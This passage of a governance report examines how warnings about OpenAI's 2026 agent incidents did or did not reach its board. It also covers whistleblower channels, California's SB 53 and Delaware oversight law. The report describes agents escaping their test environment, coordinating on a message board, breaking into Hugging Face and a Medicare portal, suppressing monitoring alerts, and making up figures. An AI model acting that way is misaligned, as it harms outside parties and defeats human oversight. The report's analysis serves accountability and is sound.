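Some allowance for hindsight is fair. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July evaluation. About 1,200 of them used the message board and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Staff who look at activity on that scale see many odd things, most of which turn out not to matter. OpenAI also argues that the agents behaved in new ways that fitted neither its security nor its safety categories. A security engineer might have seen the message board as curious model behaviour, and an alignment researcher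 might have put the internet access down to a network fault.

Still, the environment's main purpose was to keep agents apart and offline, and in May the team saw an agent break both limits. The team had reason to report this to whoever ran incident response, even without foreseeing an attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That would be a real improvement in detection, but people had already detected the problem in May and June. The failure was in getting that information to the people who could act on it. The hallway conversation about Microsoft's test in India had revealed a similar weakness in 2022.

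### What the Safety and Security Committee heard

The SSC could have asked about any of these events. There is no public evidence that it heard of the first three while they were happening.

The committee first appears in the disclosure of 21 July, where OpenAI mentions regular briefings on the new infrastructure controls "and their impact". OpenAI dated several later additions to that post, but not this passage. If it was there from the start, the committee had heard about the break-in within a day or so of OpenAI making the connection.

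This evidence is fairly good but not conclusive, because OpenAI added at least one passage to the same post without labelling it and may have added others. The statement that the committee was overseeing the review now appears undated at the top of the post, but Fortune (2026) reported it as new on 24 July.

Directors could attend every briefing on the remedy, including the new controls and how much they slow research, without learning that a team had seen the agents' message board in May. The public disclosure of 21 July didn't mention the May observation or the June alert, and OpenAI's investigators may not have known about them yet.

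On 28 July OpenAI added that it would go through its findings with the SSC and the Safety Advisory Group once the review was complete. The technical report, which followed four weeks later, names the SSC only in the closing paragraph of its plan of action. That paragraph describes the committee's role in general terms and says the investigation and remedies had been "subject to review" through the company's usual safety governance.

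The technical report doesn't give the date when the committee was first notified. Its detailed timeline runs from 20 April to 20 July and has no entry for informing executives or directors. According to the report, teams across the company reported regularly to "executive leadership" once OpenAI had identified the scope of the activity. The shorter post published the same day doesn't mention a board committee.

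METR's investigation could not fill this gap. Two of METR's staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and how they reasoned. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the May observation. OpenAI's investigation process and planned remedies were also out of scope. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike, mainly to check its understanding of what the models had done. The independent evidence about the agents is therefore strong, but the account of who knew what inside the company depends on OpenAI's own statements.

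A committee member could still have heard about the outage from an engineer before 20 July, or managers could have mentioned it in a routine security briefing. But the committee probably didn't know what the team had seen in May, since the company's own incident leaders apparently didn't know either.

If managers had briefed the SSC on 6 July, the day OpenAI wrote to JFrog, they could honestly have told the directors that agents had exploited a flaw in an internal service, that engineers had closed the hole, and that evaluations would resume the next day. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, might well have asked whether anyone had seen the agents behave like this before. The managers would have answered "no" in good faith, not knowing that someone had.

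A prompt and honest briefing can therefore leave directors misinformed if the managers giving it are misinformed. The directors could have discovered the problem only by asking for the underlying records, such as every alert the evaluation had triggered since May and the name of the person who had closed each one. Whether they could then have prevented the restart depends on the terms of the committee's approval right, which are in an unpublished contract.

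### The revised response plan

OpenAI responded by adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its AI Safety Incident Response Plan. (Misaligned behaviour means actions that conflict with what the developer or user intended.) As OpenAI described it in August, the procedure has four parts:

- a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, with a response for each level of severity;
- a route for passing on warnings, whether a monitoring system or an employee raises them;
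- a clearer list of the teams that must take part in a response;
- rules on who can pause a run, isolate a system, notify affected parties or approve a restart.

OpenAI has also connected its automated monitoring of the models' written reasoning to an alarm system meant to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity appears. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

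These changes address the failures fairly directly. The list of behaviours includes attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents, both of which the team saw in May. On 27 June, on-call staff asked whether a real event was serious enough to justify stopping. Under the new pausing rule, they would ask only whether the alert was false, which it wasn't. The rule might not have applied in June, because it covers the most severe alerts and the June alarm came from a different monitoring tool, but it at least makes pausing the default. If one named person has to approve a restart, that person has a reason to ask what the agents had been doing before the outage.

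None of the four parts mentions the board or the SSC. The procedure specifies when a warning must reach safety and security staff, but not when it must reach a director.

The Preparedness Framework's procedure for sudden risks has the same gap. OpenAI could close it here by automatically notifying the committee of any event that staff grade at the highest severity levels, so that no manager would have to decide separately whether the directors needed to know.

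OpenAI was still developing the procedure when it published this description, so the final version may include such a notice. The committee may also have its own arrangement with managers. But when OpenAI explained in detail in August how it would fix escalation, the route it described did not reach the board.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI's review of past activity also found that on 18 June an unreleased OpenAI model had accessed non-public statistics in a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian authorities on 10 September by emailing a publicly listed address. These dates come from The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, an account of a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October.

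The access was an incident, because the model got into a government system without permission. OpenAI said the model had not reached personal health records or other sensitive data. The email came twelve weeks after the access. OpenAI didn't know about the access for most of that time, but after it found out, it still waited between ten days and nearly six weeks, depending on when in August it learned.

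The model entered the portal about three weeks after the internal team noticed unauthorised internet access, and nine days before the on-call staff let the cybersecurity evaluation continue. If OpenAI had restricted its research environment in response to the May observation, the model might never have reached the portal. This is speculative, because OpenAI might have restricted only the runs in which the team had seen the problem.

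Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave evidence at the hearing. (When he was general counsel, Mira Murati checked with him whether Sam Altman's claim about a safety review was true.) Kwon apologised and said that the company "should have informed the impacted parties much sooner", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first.

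Committee members also asked why nobody had gone directly to government ministers. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*, Kwon replied that people at OpenAI had been thinking about it "as a technical situation" and had wanted to contact their technical counterparts. He accepted that this was a mistake.

Both explanations are believable, and both would also be natural reasons not to tell directors. A manager who wants all the facts before writing to a foreign government will probably want them before telling the board too. If staff classify a break-in at a government agency as a technical problem, the report goes to technical staff, although directors would immediately see that it is also a legal and diplomatic problem.

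"OpenAI learned in August" could mean that one analyst found a log entry or that the whole leadership knew. There is no public date for when the SSC heard about the portal. The technical report of 26 August covers only the Hugging Face incident and its precursors, so a director who relied on it would not have learned about Medicare.

The Australian authorities depended on OpenAI to tell them about the breach, much as a board depends on its managers. Kwon agreed that the breach might not have come to light if OpenAI had not sent its email. Jo Briskey, the MP who chairs the committee, called the incident "utterly unacceptable".

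OpenAI told the hearing that it would now notify affected parties at once, even with partial information, and that it had recently alerted the New South Wales government to another intrusion within 48 hours. Kwon credited the speed to real-time monitoring of models during tests. That is much better than twelve weeks, but it is one case, and it came when OpenAI was under intense scrutiny in Australia. The reported promise covers affected parties, and it is not clear whether directors will hear as quickly.

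OpenAI was also still finding out what its agents had done. By October it had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents, and it was spending over $500,000 a day on a review of activity going back to November 2025. Nobody could have told the committee about the events that managers discovered through this review when they happened, because nobody at the company knew about them then.

### California's lawsuit

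California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and subpoenaed OpenAI in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court. His office had negotiated the 2025 memorandum that sets out the SSC's powers.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. Bonta argues that this makes the company a "public nuisance" under state law, and he also accuses it of breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the conduct.

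California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping from their test environment, while assuring the public that it ran the tests under strict controls and constant oversight (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

Staff miss a warning sign when nobody with the authority to act understands it, and ignore it when someone with that authority understands it and carries on anyway. OpenAI comes close to conceding in its own documents that it missed signs. The June alert is the closest example in those documents of an ignored sign, because responders knew about the message board and advised continuing. But those responders were on-call staff, and nothing OpenAI has published shows that an executive or a director knew of the danger and chose to accept it.

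Bonta's office also called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested dangerous models in a flawed environment "without proper oversight". "Oversight" here most naturally refers to supervision of the tests, so the statement doesn't accuse the board of failing. However, a court examining that supervision might well want to know what the directors had heard.

Bonta blames an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, which OpenAI has not admitted. The advice in June to let the evaluation continue and the restart two days after the July incident was opened fit both that claim and an ordinary misjudgement equally well. The documents don't show commercial pressure behind either decision. Bonta also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. That would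 be a serious problem for escalation, because staff can't pass on alerts they don't receive.

No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the published reports, the stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying misaligned behaviour, and said OpenAI would keep working constructively with the attorney general's office.

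The complaint about being singled out has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models broke into real systems during testing. But it doesn't address the more specific charge about what OpenAI's staff saw in May and June and what the company did about it.

The two sides also disagree about how open OpenAI has been. Pusateri described its effort as "extensive and transparent", while Bonta's office says the company has not answered detailed questions about the incidents. If the case proceeds, the state can demand internal records that OpenAI has not published. The ticket from 27 June, any message the internal team sent in late May, and the papers managers gave the SSC in July would add most to the public account.

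## Reports that reach directors without passing through management

The person who judges a problem's severity usually also decides how far up to report it, as OpenAI's on-call staff probably did with the agents' message board in June 2026. Directors who rely on these reports will therefore tend to miss the problems that someone lower down has underestimated.

Managers have a stronger reason to keep a complaint from the board when the complaint is about them. In 2023 OpenAI's directors depended mainly on Sam Altman for information, including about whether he was being honest with them.

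### Who reads the report first

An anonymous line to the board lets employees report a problem straight to a director, or to a lawyer who works for the board and not for the chief executive. Many companies have an anonymous line that goes to their own compliance staff instead, which protects the employee's name but leaves management in control of the report.

Direct staff access lets an employee talk to a director without a manager arranging or attending the meeting. The director hears the news first-hand and can ask questions, but also learns who is complaining. OpenAI's old board learned of Microsoft's test in India this way, through a chance conversation in a hallway.

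An external assessor is an outside expert who examines the company's models or procedures. The assessor gives the board a second source of information only if directors receive the findings no later than managers do. If managers hire the assessor, read the draft and decide what to pass on, the board still depends on management for its information.

There is a decent case for letting managers sort the reports. An open reporting line attracts complaints about pay and quarrels between researchers, and part-time directors are badly placed to judge whether a worry about a training method is sound. A board can instead hire its own lawyer to sort them, but the lawyer will understand less of what the engineers write than a manager would.

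### From an open letter to OpenAI's policy

In June 2024 thirteen people, most of them current or former OpenAI employees, signed the "right to warn" letter, six of them anonymously. They asked AI companies for a "verifiably" anonymous process through which staff could raise concerns about risk with the board, among others. According to The Verge, they also wanted companies to drop non-disparagement clauses, let current and former staff raise concerns in public, and not retaliate against whistleblowers. Verifiable anonymity is a demanding standard, because employees would have to be able to check that the company couldn't identify them, rather than trust it not to try.

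OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (October 2024) met part of the request. Employees could report anonymously at any hour through a hotline called the Integrity Line, and OpenAI banned its staff from trying to identify who had used it. Reports of certain kinds of misconduct went directly to the board's Audit Committee. But OpenAI referred concerns about business and policy choices, including product launches, to the teams responsible for the subject. If an employee thought a launch was reckless but couldn't point to a broken rule, the complaint might have gone to the people planning the launch.

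OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, makes "AI Safety Concerns" a separate category. To report one, an employee needs only a good-faith concern that the technology could cause harm. Examples include noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework and gaps in launch processes. The company's Compliance team runs the Integrity Line, so it reads the report first and reviews it with "relevant subject matter experts". It may decide that the right people are already dealing with the matter, or it may escalate it to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), "as appropriate".

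This is an improvement, since the 2024 policy didn't mention the SSC. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) says the new category partly answers its earlier complaint that the policy's scope was confusing. It also points out that the experts could be internal or external. If they are internal, they may belong to the team whose work the employee is criticising.

OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30, but it sets no such times for safety concerns. A breach of OpenAI's own safety policies counts as misconduct only if it was intentional. These times therefore apply if an employee reports that a colleague deliberately skipped a test, but may not if everybody simply forgot it.

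Neither version lists a director among the people employees can report to, although the lists are only examples. The 2026 policy also gives "using non-approved communication channels" as an example of misconduct, presumably to ensure that proper records are kept. An employee who sent directors disappearing messages, as Ilya Sutskever did in 2023, might therefore now be breaking a company rule, and would have to rely on the policy's ban on retaliation taking precedence over that rule.

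Anthropic's policy is a little closer to the letter's request, because complaints about the company's Responsible Scaling Officer can go to a director. However, that channel covers only breaches of one policy.

### California's quarterly rule

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, gives managers less control over which reports reach directors by making a reporting channel compulsory for "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law's text. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* names OpenAI as the only company known to qualify as of January 2026, but others may have qualified without saying so, since developers often keep their training figures private.

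Each of these developers must give "covered employees" a reasonable internal process for anonymous reports. These employees are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. To use the process, they must believe in good faith that the company has broken the act's transparency rules, or that it poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a "catastrophic risk".

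That term has a high threshold. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

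The company must update the employee every month on its investigation. It must also share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors at least once each quarter, but it does not have to share them with an officer or director whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing.

This is a true reporting duty, and it covers complaints that managers reject, as Anthropic's quarterly updates do. LawAI considers the duty the channel's most important feature and says it gives the board an accurate overview of employees' concerns. That slightly overstates its reach, because the board is only sure to see concerns raised through this process.

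The exception for accused officers is also limited. It removes the duty to show them the complaint but doesn't plainly forbid anyone from doing so, and it doesn't mention managers below the rank of officer. The act doesn't specify who runs the process, so the first person to read a complaint could work for the accused.

The duty falls on the developer, which at OpenAI most naturally means the company, while the SSC belongs to the nonprofit. Zico Kolter should see the disclosures through his observer rights, but Paul Christiano would have to hear about them from a colleague if he stays off the company's board.

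The act doesn't protect contractors, although AI companies often use them to test models for dangerous behaviour. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists removing contractors from the protections among the amendments to the bill. OpenAI's own policy does cover them. A developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of the transparency rules, but LawAI puts the maximum fine for violating the whistleblower protections at $10,000. A lawsuit by an employee who has suffered retaliation could cost much more.

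### One complaint under the rule

Suppose the invented developer from the first section is large enough for SB 53 to apply. On the Friday before a Monday release, an engineer on its safety team finds that the weapons test ran on last month's model.

1. She checks whether she can use the channel. Assessing this kind of risk is her job, so she is a covered employee. She can't say that the new model is dangerous, because nobody has tested it. But SB 53 requires the developer to comply with its own published safety framework, and the framework requires the test, so she can report a violation of the act.
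2. She files the report anonymously on Friday afternoon. Someone in the legal department probably reads it first. The act doesn't oblige that person to open it before Monday or to delay the release.
3. The release goes ahead. Within a month she receives an update, which says that testers have repeated the test on the right model and that it passed.
4. By the end of the quarter, the directors receive her complaint along with the company's response, even though managers consider the matter closed. If the previous batch of complaints went to the board just before she filed, this could take almost three months.
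5. If she also alleged that the chief executive knew the slide was false, the company has no duty to share the complaint with him. The other directors must still get it.

Because of the rule, the directors learn that the ticked box was wrong, which they might otherwise never have found out. They learn too late to stop this release, but they can ask how the mistake got past everyone. To stop the release, the engineer would need to reach a committee member over the weekend.

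The act would be less useful for reporting the agent that tried an expired password. A single failed login falls far short of a billion dollars of damage, so an employee could report it under the act only by arguing that it revealed a breach of the framework.

LawAI identifies a risk for the engineer. She needs only good faith to use the channel, but the act protects her from retaliation only if she had "reasonable cause" for her belief. If she was sincere but careless and wrong, and the company identified her, she might have no claim under this part of the law.

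### The emails about monitoring

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models would come out on time, according to a *New York Times* investigation republished by DT Next. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures as a result.

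The reporters saw messages from the exchange, so it almost certainly took place. The account of what happened afterwards depends on employees who weren't authorised to speak. (The *Times* is also suing OpenAI over copyright.) OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the newspaper that the company takes safety concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. He didn't dispute the emails in his reported reply.

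None of the published rules would clearly have brought this warning to a director. SB 53 protects a covered employee who raises a serious enough danger with a superior, but its quarterly sharing rule applies only to reports made through the anonymous process, not to an email to an executive. Under OpenAI's policy, managers should "promptly escalate issues through the appropriate reporting pathways", but executives who had just answered the email could easily think the pathway ended with them.

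The employees could have tried again through the Integrity Line. Compliance would then have asked whether the right people had made the decision with enough information. In a sense they had, because senior executives had read the warning and chosen to continue. Compliance could therefore have closed the matter without breaking the policy.

Under SB 53, a complaint on the anonymous line would have gone to the directors anyway if it met the act's definitions. Poor monitoring might have qualified as a breach of OpenAI's published framework. So the employees had a possible route to the board, but they would have had to submit the same complaint again through the anonymous line, worded to fit the act. If they had done so early enough in the year, the directors could have heard about it before July.

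Executives at a large research company get many requests to slow down, and some of those requests are mistaken, but the reported reason for refusing this one was the release date. A board has a safety committee to consider questions like whether a deadline justifies running a test with weak monitoring. OpenAI could require any executive who turns down a written safety warning because of the schedule to copy the exchange to the SSC. This would take little effort and might lead some executives to consider warnings more carefully before replying.

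### Flagging an incident for the public

OpenAI next tried to set up a system for reporting to the public. In early September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known for months that the company's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki, and had chosen not to disclose it. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI said the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. A manager could give the same two reasons for leaving the episode out of a board paper.

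OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, along with six reports of worrying behaviour. Any employee can now flag an incident for the safety and alignment teams, who look into what happened, whether it affected anyone outside the company, and whether to disclose it. They then assign it to one of three tracks, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within twelve. Larger investigations have no fixed timetable.

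An employee can ask for public disclosure, but technical staff decide, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. None of these accounts of the process includes a step for telling directors. In simple cases, the public could read about an incident in little more than a week, while SB 53 allows up to three months before directors see an employee's anonymous complaint about it. Directors can read OpenAI's website, but they shouldn't have to learn about their own company from public sources, as the old board did with ChatGPT.

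The gap matters more for serious cases. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), OpenAI said that the Hugging Face break-in would have gone on the track for large investigations. It makes sense not to rush those public reports, since investigators need time and an outside victim may need warning first. But the delay is a good reason to have a quick private report, which the published process doesn't provide for. Managers may well brief the SSC on such cases under some other arrangement.

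Faster reporting might have made a difference in the summer. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives the dates when OpenAI discovered the behaviour described in the six reports. On 25 May it found that a model had used an exposed API key (a kind of password for software) without permission while looking up earnings figures for a Californian county. The model failed to get the figures and made them up. OpenAI published this almost four months later. On the twelve-day track, counted from the day of discovery, the report would have been due around 10 June, a month before agents used stolen credentials against Hugging Face. A director who read it might have asked whether other models were doing the same.

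### Three researchers lose their jobs

A reporting channel is of little use if employees think using it will end their careers. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information. According to Yeni Safak's *OpenAI dismisses 3 researchers over alleged data mishandling*, the *Wall Street Journal* identified them as the safety researchers Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, and reported that they had allegedly shared confidential material with an outside AI safety organisation.

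A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's board, the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They denied leaking to the press or dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They urged OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring and not to use the case as an excuse to drop outside auditors.

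Each described a different reason for the dismissal. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said OpenAI told him that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He said the company gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations.

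Wang said OpenAI had told her the reason was that she accessed an executive's email inbox. Financial Express reports her account that the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. She said she then opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive at once.

OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies and "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They wrote that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that OpenAI had never fired an employee for raising concerns. They declined to discuss individual cases, which is normal for an employer.

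Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI hasn't said what the further breach of trust was, and the commentator thezvi observes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the company didn't claim to have told the researchers either. All three had been openly alarmed about AI or critical of OpenAI. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what the company did, and very happy to be allowed to say so. OpenAI had put up with his criticism for a while, and this supports its claim that it tolerates dissent, but is also consistent with the company having lost patience. The researchers' accounts are somewhat more credible because they are specific enough for OpenAI to contradict in detail.

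The dispute also bears on direct access to directors. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes the researchers as saying that they had dealt with outside parties "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite". If so, at least some directors were hearing about the monitoring problem from someone who worked on it. A board ought to want such a source, and the dismissals removed it. It isn't public which directors these were, whether they agree with this description, or whether anyone asked them before the dismissals. It also isn't known whether the SSC looked into the case or answered the letter.

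SB 53 would only partly help the researchers. It protects disclosures to the state attorney general, federal authorities, people with authority over the employee, and covered colleagues who can investigate or correct the problem, but not to an outside evaluator such as METR. Still, if a researcher sued and proved that a protected disclosure had contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI would have to explain the breach of trust in court and show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway, for legitimate reasons.

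Employees deciding whether to report something know that OpenAI dismissed three colleagues who worked closely with outside experts, and that OpenAI and the three disagree about why. They have no court findings to settle the dispute. Even if OpenAI is in the right, some employees will probably keep quiet. The SSC could counter this by reviewing the dismissals itself and telling staff whether it was satisfied.

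### Assessors inside the company

Outsiders who find a flaw at OpenAI often have to report it to the people responsible for it. According to the *Times* investigation, researchers at the security company Hacktron told OpenAI in July that they had found a way into its systems. Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, wrote that it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit, reported a bug that exposed ChatGPT users' private chats. The report stalled until one of the foundation's analysts contacted Stuckey and friends at the company.

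Assessors who work inside the company under contract should do better. On 12 September Altman pledged to match Anthropic's promise to embed evaluators with the same access as an employee. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall short of the pledge, because each assessor gets only the access that OpenAI thinks its evaluation needs. That access may still include unreleased versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff.

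Apollo has published the most detail about its terms. Six of its people will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encouraged models to work against OpenAI covertly, whether models have tried to do so in testing or internal use, and whether monitoring would catch the reasoning behind such attempts. These questions are close to the problem the two employees had raised by email.

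Apollo will report publicly in two parts. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence, but can't ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. The terms that thezvi quotes don't give the SSC or the board their own copy. OpenAI's staff will presumably see the drafts first, since they must request the redactions. The directors could therefore see only the redacted version that the public gets, unless they ask for the full one or have a private arrangement to receive it.

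Apollo also can't publish what employees tell the assessors unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule is sensible because an assessor shouldn't publish gossip. But suppose an engineer tells an assessor that a required test never took place, and no record exists either way. If OpenAI declines to confirm this, the public report might contain only a sentence noting the refusal. OpenAI could let the assessors take such remarks privately to the SSC, whose members are already entitled to confidential information and can call the engineer themselves.

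## The legal duty of directors to be informed

Delaware law requires a company's directors to make an honest attempt to stay informed, but courts rarely hold them liable for something they failed to learn. The law applies to OpenAI's for-profit company, Anthropic and Alphabet because all three are Delaware corporations. Microsoft is incorporated in Washington and SpaceX in Texas, so those states' laws set their directors' duties.

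Directors owe this duty to the company and its shareholders. When a breach costs the company money, a shareholder can bring a "derivative" suit against the directors on the company's behalf if too many of them have conflicts of interest to decide fairly whether the company should sue. Any damages go to the company. An outside victim such as Hugging Face therefore can't use this kind of suit.

### How the duty developed

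In 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court heard a claim that directors of the manufacturer Allis-Chalmers should have known their employees were breaking antitrust law. It decided that directors with no reason for suspicion need not run "a corporate system of espionage". On a broad reading of the decision, a board could wait until it heard about problems.

Allen (1996), a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in company disputes, rejected that reading three decades later in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*. The case concerned a health-care company that had paid doctors for consulting and research while some of them were referring patients to it. The company pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million in all. Its shareholders argued that the directors should have stopped the payments to doctors.

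Allen reasoned that a board can't supervise a company without relevant and timely information. Directors must therefore try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for bringing such information to managers and the board. They can use their own judgement about how detailed the system should be.

The shareholders still got very little. Caremark had internal audits, an ethics committee and a confidential hotline, and its lawyers had advised that the contracts were lawful. Allen called the claims "extremely weak" and wrote that directors who did not know the specifics of the payments could not be faulted for that. Only a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight would make them liable. He defended this high bar by arguing that qualified people would otherwise be reluctant to serve on boards.

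In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court adopted his approach and said directors can fail either by setting up no reporting system at all or by consciously failing to monitor the one they have. Laster (2023), in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*, calls a suit over a missing system an "information-systems claim" and a suit over ignored warnings a "red-flags claim".

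Both require bad faith. Cleary Gottlieb's *Delaware Supreme Court Confirms Extremely Heavy Burden to Hold Directors Liable* explains that the directors must have known they were not doing their duty. Compliance Week describes the failed claim in *Stone* as an attempt to hold directors liable for negligence when the law required conscious neglect. The difference also affects damages, because a Delaware company can excuse its directors in advance from paying for carelessness but not for disloyalty, which includes bad faith.

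Most of these claims fail because some kind of system existed. The bank in *Stone* paid $50 million after employees failed to comply with a federal law against money laundering, but its board had set up compliance procedures and received periodic reports. A claim over a General Motors defect that had killed customers also failed, because the company had a system for reporting risk to its board and the shareholders were in effect arguing that the system should have been better. In another case, the court dismissed a claim against directors after managers had deliberately hidden the backdating of stock options from the board's audit committee.

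### Listeria at Blue Bell

In early 2015, ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries infected customers with the bacterium listeria, and three died. The company recalled all its products and laid off over a third of its workforce. A shareholder obtained the board's minutes and used them to show what the directors had heard. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Strine (2019) compared the minutes with what managers knew.

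| Date | What managers had | What the board's minutes recorded |
|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | Two positive laboratory reports from the Oklahoma plant, on the 20th and 24th | Nothing about listeria at the meeting on the 29th |
| April 2014 | More positive listeria tests, and other bacteria far above legal limits | A brief discussion of plant operations and a "good report" from an environmental regulator |
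| September 2014 | Repeated positives, in a year with ten positive tests | An outside sanitation audit had gone well |
| 19 February 2015 | Notice, six days earlier, that Texas officials had found listeria in samples | Nothing about listeria |
| 25 February 2015 | A limited recall, begun two days earlier | Regulators were working on the recall, and more information would follow |

The September entry is the most worrying. The directors heard only the good news about food safety that day, although nothing in the minutes was false.

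A lower court dismissed the case, reasoning that Blue Bell had controls and the shareholder was only complaining that they had worked badly. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed, focusing on the board, which had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The directors pointed to government inspections, safety manuals and management's regular updates on operations. Strine answered that following food regulations showed what managers were doing but did not show that the board had a way to monitor them. He called food safety "mission critical" for a company that sold essentially one product.

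The ruling let the shareholder go on to gather evidence. It did not establish that the directors had acted in bad faith, because at that stage the court had to draw reasonable inferences in the shareholder's favour.

### Two crashes at Boeing

A Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed in October 2018, and another flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people. Shareholders argued in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Delaware Court of Chancery, 2021) that Boeing's directors had failed in their duties before the first crash and again between the two.

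Their case about the earlier period resembled the one against Blue Bell. No board committee was specifically responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee dealt mainly with financial risks, and managers chose when to raise safety with the directors. JD Supra's account of the later settlement also notes an allegation that the board focused too much on rapid production.

The Lion Air crash then gave the directors an unmistakable warning. According to the complaint, they first met about it more than three weeks later, in an optional telephone call, and treated it largely as a public relations problem. The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021) reports that the court found the shareholders had sufficiently alleged both that the board had no oversight system before the first crash and that it ignored red flags afterwards.

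Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* reports that the court dismissed the claims against the officers but let most of the claims against the directors continue. The case then settled for $237.5 million, so no court decided whether the directors had broken their duty.

Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues (2021) place the *Boeing* decision in a series of cases that followed a "corporate trauma" over product safety. A shareholder needs a loss to sue over, and a near-miss seldom causes one. Courts therefore tend to examine how a company handled earlier near-misses only after a disaster, as they did with Blue Bell's test results.

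### Officers must report upward

The McDonald's case extended the duty to the people who run a company day to day. Shareholders alleged that David Fairhurst, McDonald's head of human resources from 2015 to 2019, had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and had harassed employees himself.

Laster ruled in January 2023 that officers owe a duty of oversight within their own areas. They must try to set up a system to get the information they need, and they must either deal with red flags or report them to more senior officers or the board. An officer might also have to report a particularly serious red flag in someone else's area. He reasoned that full-time officers are far better placed to spot trouble than directors who meet a few times a year.

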